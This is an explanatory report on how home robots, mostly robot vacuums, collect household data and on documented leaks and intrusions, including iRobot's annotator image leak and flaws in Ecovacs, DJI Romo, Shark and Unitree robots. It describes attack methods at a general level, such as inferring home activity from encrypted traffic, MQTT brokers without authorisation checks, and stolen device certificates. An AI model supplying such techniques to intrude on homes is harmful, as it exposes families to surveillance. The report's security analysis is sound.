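# Data collection by home robots: what is recorded, what has leaked, and who protects the household

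## What home robots record and where the data goes

A home robot is a machine that moves and senses inside a home. Nearly all home robots that people own today are robot vacuums. Household humanoids, which have arms and a roughly human shape, have only begun to reach customers. Home robots have to measure the rooms they work in, and many also take photographs. Some recordings stay on the robot and others go to the manufacturer. Some manufacturers use recordings from homes to train the software of later robots. Voice assistants (stationary devices or services that listen for spoken commands, such as Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri) raise many of the same questions.

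"Household" here means everyone whose life the device can record, including the owner, a partner, children, flatmates, guests and people who come to work there. Usually only one of them has accepted the privacy notice, the company document on what data the company collects and how it uses it. A bystander is a person whom the device records but who neither bought it nor agreed to its terms. Bystanders can be visitors or people who have lived with the robot for years. *Bystander Privacy in Smart Homes* (Saqib, He and colleagues, 2025), a review of 63 papers, includes nannies who work in view of a baby monitor, flatmates without access to a device's controls, and teenagers whose parents follow their movements through a smart lock.

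### How many there are

Manufacturers shipped 32.72 million home cleaning robots in 2025, 20.1% more than the year before, according to *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026) by the market research firm IDC. The total includes machines for lawns, windows and swimming pools, but nearly three quarters, or roughly 24 million, were vacuums. IDC counted 6.563 million robot vacuums in the first quarter of 2026 (东方财富网, *IDC：第一季度全球家用清洁机器人市场出货893.6万台 同比增长36.7%*, 2026) and 7.885 million in the second (박, *로보락, 글로벌 로봇청소기 1위…점유율 23.7%*, 2026), or about 14.4 million in half a year. Five companies (Roborock, Dreame, Ecovacs, Xiaomi and Mova) shipped 75% of the second-quarter vacuums, so a few firms make the privacy decisions for most of the homes that buy one.

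The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, instead counts sales by a sample of suppliers and does not scale the total up to the whole industry. The 238 service robot suppliers in its sample, both members and non-members, sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Full-size humanoids are still a tiny share of the sample, at about 7,000, all for commercial and professional use. None of these figures is a count of cameras in homes, since many vacuums navigate without one. A few models also have no internet connection.

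### What each sensor gives away

| Sensor | What it measures | What someone with the data could work out |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour images or video | Possessions, faces, state of dress, papers on a table |
| Microphone | Sound | Conversations, who is speaking, whether anyone is in |
| Laser rangefinder (lidar) | Distance to nearby surfaces, from reflected laser light | Floor plan, room sizes, where the furniture stands |
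| Depth camera | Distance to each point in view | Shapes of objects and bodies, even without a colour image |
| Bump and wheel sensors | Collisions, turns and distance travelled | A rough floor plan, cluttered areas, hours of use |
| Wi-Fi | The robot's network connection, with the timing and volume of its traffic | Cleaning schedule, use of the app, presence and absence |

The floor plan is the most common of these products. *What your robot vacuum knows about you*, by the Australian consumer group CHOICE, reports that 11 of the 12 robot vacuums the group reviewed made maps. Arlec and Roborock told CHOICE that the maps stay on the robot. Other brands send them to a server, especially when the owner wants to view them in the phone app. Some models with cameras can recognise more than 100 kinds of object, according to their makers. Many of the apps log the phone's location and the owner's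 activity in the app, as well as account details.

A year of time-stamped maps shows more than a home's layout, such as when the spare room acquired a cot or which weeks the robot ran in an empty flat. An outsider may be able to infer household activity from network traffic alone, without the maps. *Investigating the Privacy Risk of Using Robot Vacuum Cleaners in Smart Environments* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers passively monitored the traffic of one popular vacuum, iRobot's Roomba i7. The paper reports recognisable traffic patterns for a scheduled cleaning, for use of the app and for removal of the dust bin, which someone has to be at home to do.

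Sensors can also pick up information that their designers never intended them to collect. A laser rangefinder measures distance, but sound makes nearby objects vibrate very slightly, and the vibration changes the light that comes back. In *Spying with Your Robot Vacuum Cleaner*, Sami, Dai and colleagues (2020) used this effect to turn a vacuum's rangefinder into a crude microphone. They played more than 30,000 clips of spoken digits and music, totaling over 19 hours, through a computer speaker and a TV soundbar. Their system identified the digits with about 91% accuracy and the music with about 90%. Telling ten digits apart is much easier than transcribing a conversation, so the system is still some way from a working listening device. But the lack of a microphone doesn't guarantee that a robot can't pick up speech.

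A humanoid robot with three cameras, each running at an assumed 30 frames a second, produces 324,000 frames an hour (3 × 30 × 3,600). A person looking at one frame every second would need 90 hours to see them all. Most of the frames are nearly identical to their neighbours, and nobody would want to look at, or pay to upload, every one. Software has to select which frames to keep and which to send, and the rules for that selection determine what leaves the home.

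### How a robot differs from a fixed camera

The owner of a fixed camera decides where it points, and other people can learn where that is and stay out of view or cover the lens. This is harder with a robot, which moves between rooms and needs its sensors to work. *Privacy at Home* (2020), a paper on sensors and robots in the homes of elderly people, points out that a robot uses its sensors to locate itself and react to its surroundings, so covering the camera can mean giving up the cleaning. The paper adds that a robot's sensors, and what they do, may not be obvious. A robot's shape can also mislead people. *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots* (Windl, Leusmann and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier interviews in which people assumed that a humanoid robot's camera worked like human eyes and could not record what was behind its back.

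A robot that tracks its own position can attach a location to every image, so a photograph of a pill bottle can also show that the bottle is beside the bed in the second bedroom. A robot with arms that can fold laundry can also open the drawer where the laundry goes and record what is inside. A companion robot that adapts to its owner has to accumulate experience over long periods. *Beyond Tasks* (2026), which proposes robots of this kind, acknowledges that the perception needed for richer interaction also increases the amount and sensitivity of the information available to the system.

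Windl and colleagues asked 90 people to rate their privacy concern, on a 100-point scale, about 12 imaginary smart assistants. The descriptions combined three levels of physical ability with four levels of movement: fixed in place, moving along a set path, moving freely on one floor, and moving anywhere in the home. Concern rose with each level of movement, and movement had a larger effect than physical ability. However, participants were reacting to short descriptions, and each person saw all 12 and could compare them. People seem to raise movement as a concern less often without that prompt. In *Is it always watching?* (2025), an interview study on social robots for the home, many participants did not focus on mobility, though a few did, and one imagined the robot going through a purse to look at credit cards.

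### The path of one photograph

Some home robots analyse sensor data themselves, without sending it to a company's servers. This is called on-device processing. For example, a robot vacuum might photograph a dressing gown on a bedroom floor, use a recognition model to class it as an obstacle, and steer round it. Roborock says that its obstacle recognition works this way. According to Roborock's *Trust Center*, a page on the company's privacy design last updated in January 2026, the robot then stores the photo in encrypted form. At this point, no person has seen the photo. Many robots built for social interaction instead rely on other computers to process their sensor data.

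When the owner opens the app to see what the robot avoided, the photo travels through the company's cloud to the phone. Anyone else who has the phone or the account password can see it too. Roborock says that its cloud acts only as a temporary channel and stores nothing, and that the phone deletes its copy when the owner closes the picture. The company describes the protection as "end-to-end TLS encryption", which doesn't make clear whether it could view the photo in transit. TLS, the standard encryption of the web, protects a connection between two machines. If one connection runs from the robot to the server and another from the server to the phone, the server handles a readable picture in between, but if only the robot and the phone hold the keys, the server can't read it.

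Other brands may keep the photo on the server. Some told CHOICE that they delete object pictures straight after recognition, others that they keep them in the cloud if the owner asks to view them. Dreame stores the photos and clips that owners save while watching live through the robot's camera. Once a picture is on a company's servers, employees with the right permissions can view it and, depending on the arrangement, so can the firm that hosts the servers. Outsiders can rarely tell how tightly a company controls this access. In an older round of tests, Consumer Reports' *Is Your Robotic Vacuum Sharing Data About You?* found that every manufacturer encrypted sensitive information, but that Samsung, Ecovacs and Shark disclosed too little about how they limit and monitor their employees' access.

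If the recognition model cannot classify the dressing gown, a person may have to. According to CHOICE's summary of Ecovacs's privacy policy, the robot photographs an unfamiliar object and asks the user for consent to share the image. If the company's AI also fails to identify the object, employees of its affiliates in China view the picture. Ecovacs says that its devices blur any area where they detect a human shape, but a person they fail to detect would not be blurred. Naming what an image shows is the core of annotation, in which people label images or sound so that a model can learn from them. An annotator might draw an outline around the gown and tag it "clothing". Companies often pass this work to contractors, and it may go through several firms and be done on a different continent from the household.

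The labelled picture then joins a training set, where engineers can open it. Labelled pictures are enough to improve a recognition model, but a robot also needs a control model, which researchers call a policy, to turn sensor readings into movements. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of robot security and privacy, describe a policy as a function that takes everything the robot has observed so far, together with the current plan, and returns the next action. Training it requires frames paired with a record of what the arm or wheels did next, often from a person's demonstration that the model learns to imitate. The company then installs the finished model in robots in other people's homes. The installed model doesn't include the picture file, but it can retain recoverable details of particular training examples, which researchers call memorisation. Roborock says it trains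 obstacle recognition only on data from simulated homes and its voice model only on recordings from its laboratories.

During teleoperation, a person elsewhere controls the robot and sees through its cameras, so a stranger can see into the room as soon as the session starts, before anyone has selected a frame. The International Federation of Robotics says that current humanoid applications often still require teleoperation. When the camera images and the operator's commands are recorded together, they form the pairs of observations and actions that a control model learns from, so a session spent folding laundry can also produce training data.

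### Four ways the data gets out

Recordings can reach someone the household did not expect in four ways, and the evidence on each is of a different kind.

1. The terms allow it. The company collects, shares or trains on data as its privacy notice permits, and the household has not read the notice or has not grasped what it covers. For a bystander, who agreed to nothing, all such collection may come as a surprise.
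2. Staff or contractors misuse access that they hold for their work. Annotators who labelled images from iRobot's test vacuums, for example, shared at least 15 of them in social media groups, as MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) recounts.
3. A security flaw lets an outsider in, whether through the robot, the app, the home network or the company's servers.
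4. Another member of the household, or the police, obtains the recording. A partner with the account password can watch through the robot without breaking into anything. Roborock, like other companies, makes an exception for disclosures that the law requires.

A protection that works against one of these can be useless against another. Strong encryption keeps out an eavesdropper on the network but doesn't stop a company from training on the data if its terms permit that. A gesture password, such as the one Roborock requires for video calls, stops a stranger but perhaps not a spouse who has watched the owner draw it. Unlike these measures, data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping only the data needed for a stated purpose, helps in all four cases, because nobody can leak, sell or subpoena a photograph that the robot never kept. One incident can also belong under two headings. The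 iRobot testers knew that their vacuums were sending video to the company, so the collection was within the terms, but the sharing was not.

### The claim that the problem is underexamined

Several researchers say that different parts of this subject have had too little attention. Gong and colleagues, who sorted 96 papers on robots that run on large general-purpose AI models, write that earlier reviews focused mainly on security attacks and defences and left privacy "comparatively underexplored". Saqib and colleagues found no earlier review devoted to bystanders in smart homes, although they collected 51 original studies with human participants on the subject. Windl and colleagues write that there was little research on how a robot should show people that its camera or microphone is on.

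A broader claim is that a company that trains its robots on recordings from homes has a reason to want more, and more varied, recordings than a robot needs to clean any one home. On this view, manufacturers and households have a conflict of interest over the data, and researchers, buyers and regulators have so far paid too little attention to it.

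## Security tests and network measurements

Outsiders can learn what a home robot does without relying on the company's privacy notice. They can buy one, try to break into it, and record what it sends over the network. Government agencies, universities and hobbyists have done this, though only with a small number of models.

### The South Korean test of September 2025

On 2 September 2025 the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) and the Korea Consumer Agency published the results of a joint test of six robot vacuums. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Security flaws found in Ecovacs, Dreame robot vacuums*, they checked 40 criteria in three groups: the phone app, the maker's policies on updates and personal data, and the device itself, including its hardware, network connection and firmware (the software built into it). The paper's later article, *‘Top tier’ security?* (2025), names all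 six models, and *Robot Vacuums With Cameras Found Vulnerable to Hacking*, from the trade site ChannelNews, gives more detail on individual flaws.

| Model | Weaknesses reported |
|---|---|
| Samsung Bespoke AI Steam | Firmware settings |
| LG CodeZero R9 All-in-One AI | Firmware settings |
| Roborock S9 MaxV Ultra | Firmware settings |
| Narwal Freo Z Ultra | Firmware settings; photos taken while cleaning open to people the app had not verified |
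| Ecovacs Deebot X8 Pro Omni | Firmware settings; hardware protection; photos open in the same way; malicious files could be planted in the owner's photo album |
| Dreame X50 Ultra | Firmware settings; hardware protection; outsiders could turn on the camera and open the photo gallery; owners' names and contact details could leak |

ChannelNews adds that an attacker could use the Dreame camera flaw to watch live video only if permissions had been shared. The accounts also differ on how many products had weak user authentication. Asia Business Daily's *Some Robot Vacuum Cleaners Pose Privacy Invasion and Personal Information Leakage Risks* reports three, while Korea JoongAng Daily lists Narwal and Ecovacs and describes the Dreame flaw separately.

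The agencies thought abuse was unlikely in normal use because it would take a skilled attacker. KISA said the manufacturers had since fixed the problems it told them to address immediately. Asia Business Daily's *Security Vulnerabilities Found in Cameras of Chinese Robot Vacuums* confirms this for Dreame's leak of personal details. For the more general weaknesses, such as the firmware settings, all six companies submitted only improvement plans. The agencies may not have been able to demand more. As late as July 2026, South Korea had no minimum security standard for connected devices and no procedure for ordering improvements, according to 류 (2026), in *사물인터넷(IoT) 활용 갈수록 늘어나는 데”…보안인증 의무화 논의 시급*.

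The Chinese makers had advertised their vacuums with slogans such as "Top-tier security" and claimed to comply with EN 303 645, a European security standard for connected consumer devices. The Consumer Agency said they had failed to maintain security updates or protect user data as the certification required. An official at a certification body told Korea JoongAng Daily that the vacuums did meet basic European standards and that the Korean test was stricter. If so, a vacuum can pass the basic check required for certification and still let a stranger open its photo album.

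### Did the test favour Korean brands?

The Australian review site CyberShack dismissed the story as a "media beat-up" meant to promote Korean vacuums. It objected that nobody could find the report on the agencies' websites, that no models were named, and that the news came out during IFA, the Berlin electronics fair where manufacturers show new products. It also pointed out that the public catalogue of software flaws had no open entries for those brands, and claimed that camera images never go to the maker's cloud.

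The Korean press named the models. Digital Policy Alert's *Internet and Security Agency and Consumer Agency released security assessment findings* gives the date and main findings of the release. Some brands told CHOICE that they keep object photos in the cloud when owners ask to view them. CyberShack also criticizes other media for not mentioning that the companies had patched the issues, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that there was nothing to patch.

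There were still grounds for suspicion, because KISA helps run a security certification scheme that had given one of the compared products its top grade. Samsung announced the grade for its new vacuum on the morning of the release, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics Robot Vacuum Cleaner, Highest Security Certification* (2025). Samsung has used security as a selling point since, and an executive promised "robust security" at the launch of its next model, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung and LG bet on security features* (2026). The press accounts give the three groups of criteria but not the scores for the 40 individual criteria, so readers can't check how the agencies arrived at the higher overall ratings for Samsung and LG.

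In 2026 the same agencies also tested ten internet-connected cameras on 37 items, as 방 (2026) reports in *KISA, 시중 IP카메라 10종 보안 점검...3개 제품 미흡*. They chose the products based partly on online sales rankings and a consumer survey. Three cameras had authentication so weak that an attacker could download other people's footage or operate the camera. These three included the FineVu K11, from a Korean brand, but none of the cameras from the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Dahua and Hikvision, so the agencies seem willing to criticise Korean products. All ten cameras had weak firmware settings, as did all six vacuums.

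Samsung and LG gained no market share after the vacuum test, at least at first, according to Asia Business Daily's *Roborock's Throne Shaken... Dreame and Ecovacs Ignite 'Chinese Robot Vacuum War'*, but that is poor evidence about whether the test was meant to win them customers. A better reason to believe the specific flaws is that the manufacturers could try to reproduce them and responded with fixes. The overall ranking deserves less confidence. "Chinese brands failed" is too crude a summary, since these accounts describe no flaw specific to the Roborock.

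### What encrypted traffic gives away

Encryption hides the contents of a robot's messages but not their size, their timing or the addresses they travel between. An internet provider, or anyone else who can monitor the connection, can see this metadata. In *Investigating the Privacy Risk of Using Robot Vacuum Cleaners in Smart Environments*, Ulsmåg, Lin and Lee used a Roomba i7 to measure how reliably this metadata reveals events in a household.

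The researchers ran the vacuum in a home in Oslo for a month, then recorded two weeks of standby traffic for comparison. Next they triggered six kinds of event ten times each, recording the traffic each time. They filtered out routine traffic and listed the sizes of the first 20 or so data packets in each recording. An algorithm then searched for combinations of sizes that appeared in all ten recordings of an event, and they used each such combination as that event's signature. Finally, they reset the robot, moved it to a home in Drammen with a different layout, and repeated all 60 events to see whether the Oslo signatures still worked.

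| Event | Recognised in Drammen, out of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning on a schedule | 10 | 0 |
| Use of the phone app | 10 | 0 |
| Removal of the dust bin | 7 | 0 |
| Cleaning started by another smart device | 6 | 10 |
| Cleaning started from the app | 0 | 0 |
| Cleaning started with the button on the robot | 0 | 0 |

The result for app use comes from a looser version of the signature, as the strict version recognised none of the ten. The signature for cleaning started by another device fired 16 times but was correct only six times, a precision of 0.375. Such a cleaning can begin when the owner's phone leaves the house, so detecting it reliably would have been one of the more direct ways to tell that a home was empty.

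Three signatures also worked in a second home, which shows that encryption alone doesn't hide a household's routine. But the test covered only one robot, and the signatures are exact packet sizes, which a software update could change. The robot also had its own access point, so the recordings contained no traffic from televisions or phones, which a real eavesdropper would have to separate out. The false-alarm counts come from 60 short recordings, so a signature with none could still produce many over a month of ordinary use.

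The contents of the messages would reveal much more. Ulsmåg and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Neato vacuums, which had weak cryptography and shared private keys between devices. The researchers who broke into the system could work out owners' daily schedules, the size of their homes, how many people lived there and whether they had pets.

According to Gong and colleagues, researchers have used similar analysis of encrypted traffic to identify the movements of industrial robots and reconstruct their workflows. In homes, multimedia devices may reveal more than a vacuum does. *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2025), a study of what a neighbour can infer from a home's encrypted wireless signals, found that these devices gave the most insight into what people were doing.

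### LidarPhone, the laser rangefinder as a microphone

In a 2020 experiment known as LidarPhone, Sami and colleagues identified spoken digits and music from a vacuum's laser readings. To use the method in a real home, an attacker would need control of the robot's software, partly to stop the laser from spinning. A spinning beam returns to the same spot only a few times a second, while speech makes objects vibrate hundreds of times a second, so the laser has to stay on one object to follow the sound. Sami and colleagues recommended that manufacturers prevent anyone from extracting such precise readings.

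Later work on vacuums has mostly studied more ordinary weaknesses in apps, cloud permissions and firmware. This makes sense because an attacker with enough control to stop the laser from spinning could often turn on the camera or microphone instead. LidarPhone matters most for robots without a camera or microphone, which their owners may have chosen for that reason.

### Measurements on humanoids

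The most detailed public measurements of a humanoid concern the Unitree G1, a Chinese robot used mainly by laboratories and developers. In a ten-minute recording, described in *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) saw the robot send a status report of about 4.5 kilobytes to remote servers every 300 seconds, without notifying the operator. The reports contained battery readings, the robot's orientation, joint torque and temperature, a list of running services, and computer load, but no pictures or sound. They call the G1 a "covert surveillance node", which suggests more than this evidence shows.

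The G1 has cameras, microphones and a laser scanner, and it sends their data unencrypted over the local network, where anyone else connected could read it. It also has software for streaming video to the cloud, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that they could not confirm from their limited inspection that the robot was sending out audio, video or maps. A later survey, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), nevertheless describes reports that the G1 repeatedly sends audio to distant servers.

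A 4.6-kilobyte report every 300 seconds averages about 120 bits a second, but the paper gives the main connection's rate as 1.03 megabits a second, more than 8,000 times as much. Either most of the traffic was something other than status reports, or the rate is wrong or describes a brief burst. The paper doesn't explain the gap. Its comparison table also lists the G1 as having no hard-coded secrets, while the text describes encryption keys hard-coded across the whole fleet. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, a security company whose own AI hacking tool features in the paper, so a replication by someone without a product to sell would be valuable.

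There is stronger evidence that the G1 can be hacked. The 2025 paper describes a flaw in its Bluetooth set-up that let anyone in range take full control. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that in August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published a way to take over the G1 EDU by Bluetooth without a password, including the computer that runs its cameras. Unitree had closed part of this route on its servers in July and released new firmware on 1 September. Laflamme has not checked whether the firmware stops the attack.

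### From Alexa commands to advertising

Tests of this kind show what leaves a device, but not what the company does with it. Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues (2023) partly got round this limit for Amazon's Alexa by studying advertisements. In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, they set up Echo speakers for invented users, each of whom used Alexa apps, known as skills, on a theme such as fashion or pets. They then browsed the web as these users and compared the advertisements, and the prices that advertisers bid to show them, with those for a user with no such history.

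The researchers concluded that Amazon inferred people's interests from how they used its speaker and targeted advertisements accordingly. Outside advertisers bid up to 30 times as much for some of the invented users as for the comparison user. That was the largest difference, not the typical one, and auction prices vary for many reasons. Amazon has also rebuilt Alexa since the study.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on robot vacuums. It would be harder, because a floor plan doesn't point to an obvious product the way a question about dog food does.

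### From tested models to real homes

A successful test attack proves that the attack was possible on that device with the software it had at the time. The result can go out of date quickly, and official advice about it can be wrong. In September 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA told owners of two Eufy vacuums with serious flaws to install version 1.6.4 or later. In October it corrected this to 1.4.6 for one model and 3.1.36 for the other, according to 日本時事新聞's *ロボット掃除機「Eufy」2機種に欠陥 米CISAが修正版の番号を訂正* (2026).

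Tests can't show how often anyone uses a flaw against a household. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) describes a researcher who found that one Shark vacuum could send commands to others. The researcher watched a single cloud region for 24 hours and saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers, of which about 674,000 responded to a probe. These figures estimate how many machines might have been exposed. The researcher had taken control of only one, a second vacuum bought for the purpose, and Modern Robotics found no public evidence that criminals had used the flaw before the company fixed it. Counting the homes that intruders have accessed through robots would require the manufacturers' access logs, which might be incomplete.

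The same caution applies to counts of flaws. A database launched in December 2026 by the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, has 255 records specific to robots. Attackers could exploit 167 of them over a network with no login and no action by the user, and only 127 have a confirmed fix, Modern Robotics reports. The records cover published flaws in many kinds of robot, so the proportions don't apply to household vacuums. Researchers also have more reason to publish when they find a flaw. Ulsmåg and colleagues mention a 2022 test in which the Roborock S7 vacuum was judged reasonably secure apart from one weakness on the local network. The test didn't cover the cloud service.

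The Korean test covered five of the 16 manufacturers in Consumer Reports' robot vacuum ratings, and the work on iRobot, Shark and Eufy brings the total to eight. The Korean test included three of the five companies that ship the most robot vacuums (Roborock, Dreame and Ecovacs) but not the other two, Xiaomi and Mova. The tests described here cover roughly a dozen models. There is no good public count of models on sale, but 16 brands with several models each would have far more than that. Coverage is somewhat better than the model count suggests, because manufacturers often use the same app and servers for many models, and a flaw there can affect all of them. Hardware test results are much less informative about a manufacturer's other models.

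AI is making security testing easier, which should help. 김 (2026) reports in *피지컬AI도 보안 비상…상용 로봇 3종서 38개 취약점 발견* that an AI tool given only the product names found 38 flaws in three commercial robots. AI also helps people who aren't security researchers. In *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes an owner who used an AI coding assistant to connect a game controller to a DJI Romo vacuum and ended up with access to thousands of others.

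## Leaks and intrusions involving robot vacuums

Outside of security tests, journalists, courts or the companies involved have described only a handful of leaks and intrusions. The best known involve test images from iRobot, hijacked Ecovacs vacuums, DJI's Romo vacuum and a married couple in Taiwan. In July 2026, a researcher published a flaw in Shark vacuums that closely resembles the one in the Romo.

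### iRobot's test images

In 2020 iRobot, the US company that created the Roomba, was using development versions of the Roomba J7 to collect pictures inside the homes of employees and paid data collectors. It wanted the pictures to teach its vacuums to recognise obstacles. Eileen Guo, who investigated the case for MIT Technology Review, described how the pictures leaked in Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* (2023). The robots sent them to iRobot's servers, and iRobot shared them with contractors such as Scale AI, a San Francisco data-labelling company. Gig workers in Venezuela did some of the labelling and posted screenshots in private groups on Facebook and the chat app Discord.

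Guo said the workers weren't trying to violate anyone's privacy but wanted help identifying strange shapes in homes that looked very different from those in Venezuela. One picture showed a boy of perhaps eight or nine looking curiously at the robot. Another showed a woman on the toilet with her face visible. iRobot's contractor let strangers see this picture only for context, with a note not to tag it.

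The 15 images are the ones that reached the journalists. MIT Technology Review thought there were probably more online, based on interviews with annotators and researchers who study annotation. Only some of the 15 showed people, so the figure is not a count of victims. The confirmed harm is that strangers saw and shared intimate pictures of recognisable people, including a child. Neither Guo's interview nor the magazine's follow-up article reports that anyone used the pictures to trace or threaten the people in them.

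iRobot replied that the people in the pictures had consented and were not customers. Its chief executive, Colin Angle, wrote on LinkedIn that the images came from "paid data collectors and employees" who had signed agreements. The company told Marketplace that each development robot had a visible sticker warning of video recording, and that the robots had special hardware and software that retail models lack. It also said its retail J-series vacuums immediately delete any image in which they detect a person.

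Nearly a dozen people who had tested iRobot products between 2019 and 2022 then contacted MIT Technology Review to dispute this. Half a dozen of them supplied similar versions of a test agreement of about 1,300 words. They had agreed to let iRobot use their video and images for "machine learning and object detection", but the agreements never explicitly stated that people would look at the images. An iRobot spokesman said that tests meant for annotation had their own terms, and that the company couldn't be sure these testers had taken part in the project concerned. iRobot declined to show the journalists those terms.

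The testers differed in how well they had understood the data collection. One had skimmed the terms and missed the part about sharing video with third parties. Another, an engineer named Greg, expected people to review the exceptions that the software couldn't handle, but not nearly so much of the material. Igor, who works in IT for a bank, thought iRobot had disclosed the recording responsibly but objected that a contractor had been able to export the pictures. Testers received gift cards worth $30 to $120. One got $30 for three months of daily recording, or about 33 cents a day.

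iRobot's reply is good evidence that the testers knew about the cameras. It is weaker on who would see the pictures, and weaker still on everyone else in the home. The company said the agreement encouraged testers to keep anything sensitive, "including children", out of the robot's way, which left a parent to manage a camera that moves around by itself. On the other hand, the distinction between testers and customers does matter. Guo had worried that iRobot was using customers' images and was somewhat relieved to learn that it wasn't, so the case doesn't show that a Roomba from a shop sends pictures to annotators.

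After MIT Technology Review asked about the images, iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI. iRobot said it had notified the people in the 15 images, but didn't answer when asked whether it would notify other testers. It promised measures to prevent another leak but didn't tell Guo what they were. Angle's post also criticised MIT Technology Review for publishing censored versions of the images, according to PC Gamer's *Roomba testers found sensitive images uploaded to social media*. Greg advised anyone considering a Roomba not to buy one.

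### The Ecovacs hijackings

On 3 October 2024 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation showed that a researcher could break into an Ecovacs vacuum over Bluetooth and stream live video and sound from the home of a family that had agreed to the demonstration. Ecovacs had not fixed the flaw despite an earlier warning, according to *Robot Vacuum Security Breach Exposes Privacy Risks*, an entry in the OECD's online monitor of AI incidents. The entry lists the Deebot X2 among the affected models.

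In 2024, hackers took over Ecovacs vacuums and used them to chase pets and yell racist slurs, according to *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, Digitpatrox's repost of a report by the technology site The Verge. The article doesn't give the number of robots. Beyond this confirmed harm, the hackers could probably see the rooms, since they could follow pets around them, but that doesn't establish whether they watched for long beforehand or saved any video.

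The Bluetooth attack that the ABC demonstrated doesn't explain the hijackings either, because an attacker has to be near the home, within radio range, to start it. Strangers who hijack vacuums from a distance need another way in, such as a stolen password or a weakness in the company's servers.

Ecovacs's handling of the warning is the most damaging part of the record, because the company could have fixed the Bluetooth flaw before a television network used it. The day after the demonstration, the ABC also reported that Ecovacs collected photos and audio from its vacuums to train AI. Nearly a year later, in the South Korean test of September 2025, another Ecovacs model let people access photos without the app verifying them. That was a different weakness, but it suggests the publicity hadn't led Ecovacs to check its other products thoroughly.

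### DJI's Romo

In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, who lives in Barcelona and leads AI strategy at a vacation rental company, wrote an app to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers. When the app connected, thousands of other people's vacuums responded as well as his own.

A server that connects owners to their robots has to establish who is asking (authentication) and decide what that person may see or control (authorisation). Azdoufal's app presented a genuine token, the digital key that belonged to his own Romo, and DJI's server correctly accepted it. But the server did not then limit him to his own robot, as if a guest's valid hotel key card opened every room.

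The Romo uses MQTT, a common messaging system for connected devices. Each device sends its messages to a central server, called a broker, under a label called a topic. An app subscribes to topics and can use a wildcard to subscribe to all of them at once. The broker is supposed to refuse subscriptions to other customers' topics, but DJI's broker had no rule to do this (DroneXL, 2026). DJI pointed out that the robots' connections had always used TLS encryption, but this didn't protect the messages from Azdoufal, because the server he was connected to sent him everyone's messages in readable form.

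The Verge's reporter watched Azdoufal's laptop list 6,700 devices in 24 countries in nine minutes. The robots sent their serial numbers, the rooms they were cleaning and the obstacles they had encountered. The reporter then gave Azdoufal the serial number of a Romo that a colleague had been reviewing. Azdoufal could see that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and within minutes the robot had transmitted an accurate floor plan. Storing maps locally instead of in the cloud, which DroneXL had earlier praised the Romo for doing, gave little protection here because the robot would send its map when someone requested it through the server.

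Some of the coverage overstates the evidence on live video. Nobody has shown that Azdoufal looked into a stranger's home, though DJI accepts that the flaw could have let someone watch live video without permission. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* says that his credentials gave access to live video and microphone audio from nearly 7,000 vacuums. Azdoufal said he had tried the cameras with a friend. He showed the reporter his own robot's video without entering its security PIN, and an acquaintance in France used a limited version of the app to watch through his own Romo. DJI had blocked access to other people's cameras and microphones before the demonstration.

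The figure of "roughly 7,000" is 6,700 rounded up, and the figure of more than 10,000 includes DJI's portable power stations, which use the same servers but have no cameras. The 6,700 includes only devices that made contact during nine minutes, so robots that were offline are missing. The Verge says that each robot sent data every three seconds. At that rate, 6,700 robots would send about 1.2 million messages in nine minutes (6,700 × 180), but the laptop had collected only a little over 100,000. Perhaps many robots appeared late in the count or sent data less often while idle.

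DJI says it found the problem in an internal review in late January and released patches on 8 and 10 February. Azdoufal doubts that the company found it on its own. A DJI spokesperson told The Verge that the company had resolved the issue, but about half an hour later the reporter watched thousands of robots appear on Azdoufal's screen. DJI explained that the first patch had not reached all of its servers. Azdoufal's access ended by the next morning.

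DJI first said that nearly all the activity it identified came from researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions". It later said it had found no evidence that anyone misused user data, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes*. Both statements can be true, but the second is more reassuring. An investigator who can't tell what someone did with a video feed would also find no evidence of misuse.

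DJI promised Azdoufal $30,000 for one of his discoveries, without saying which. He had reported other flaws, including the PIN bypass and one that The Verge considered too serious to describe. DroneXL reported that at least one flaw was still unfixed as of 17 February, and DJI said it would fix it within weeks. The Romo already had several security certifications, including one for EN 303 645, the same European standard that the Chinese makers in the Korean test had advertised.

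### The Shark flaw of July 2026

A similar mistake turned up at a much larger scale a few months later. The researcher known as tokay0, who got one Shark vacuum to send commands to others, used a digital certificate taken from a single machine, and the cloud servers for a whole region accepted it. Edwin Shuttleworth, a security tester, told Rogerson it was a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure".

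The vacuums passed short commands from the cloud straight to their operating system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*. An attacker could therefore run almost any program on the robot, watch through its camera if it had one, and copy its map and the home's Wi-Fi password. Roughly 674,000 vacuums answered the researcher's probe, 44% of those he saw on the network.

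SharkNinja, the manufacturer, tells customers in its *Connected Devices Privacy Notice* that images from the vacuum's camera "stay on your machine" and that the company doesn't access them. That may accurately describe SharkNinja's own practice, but it offered no protection against an outsider who could command the vacuum to send its images elsewhere.

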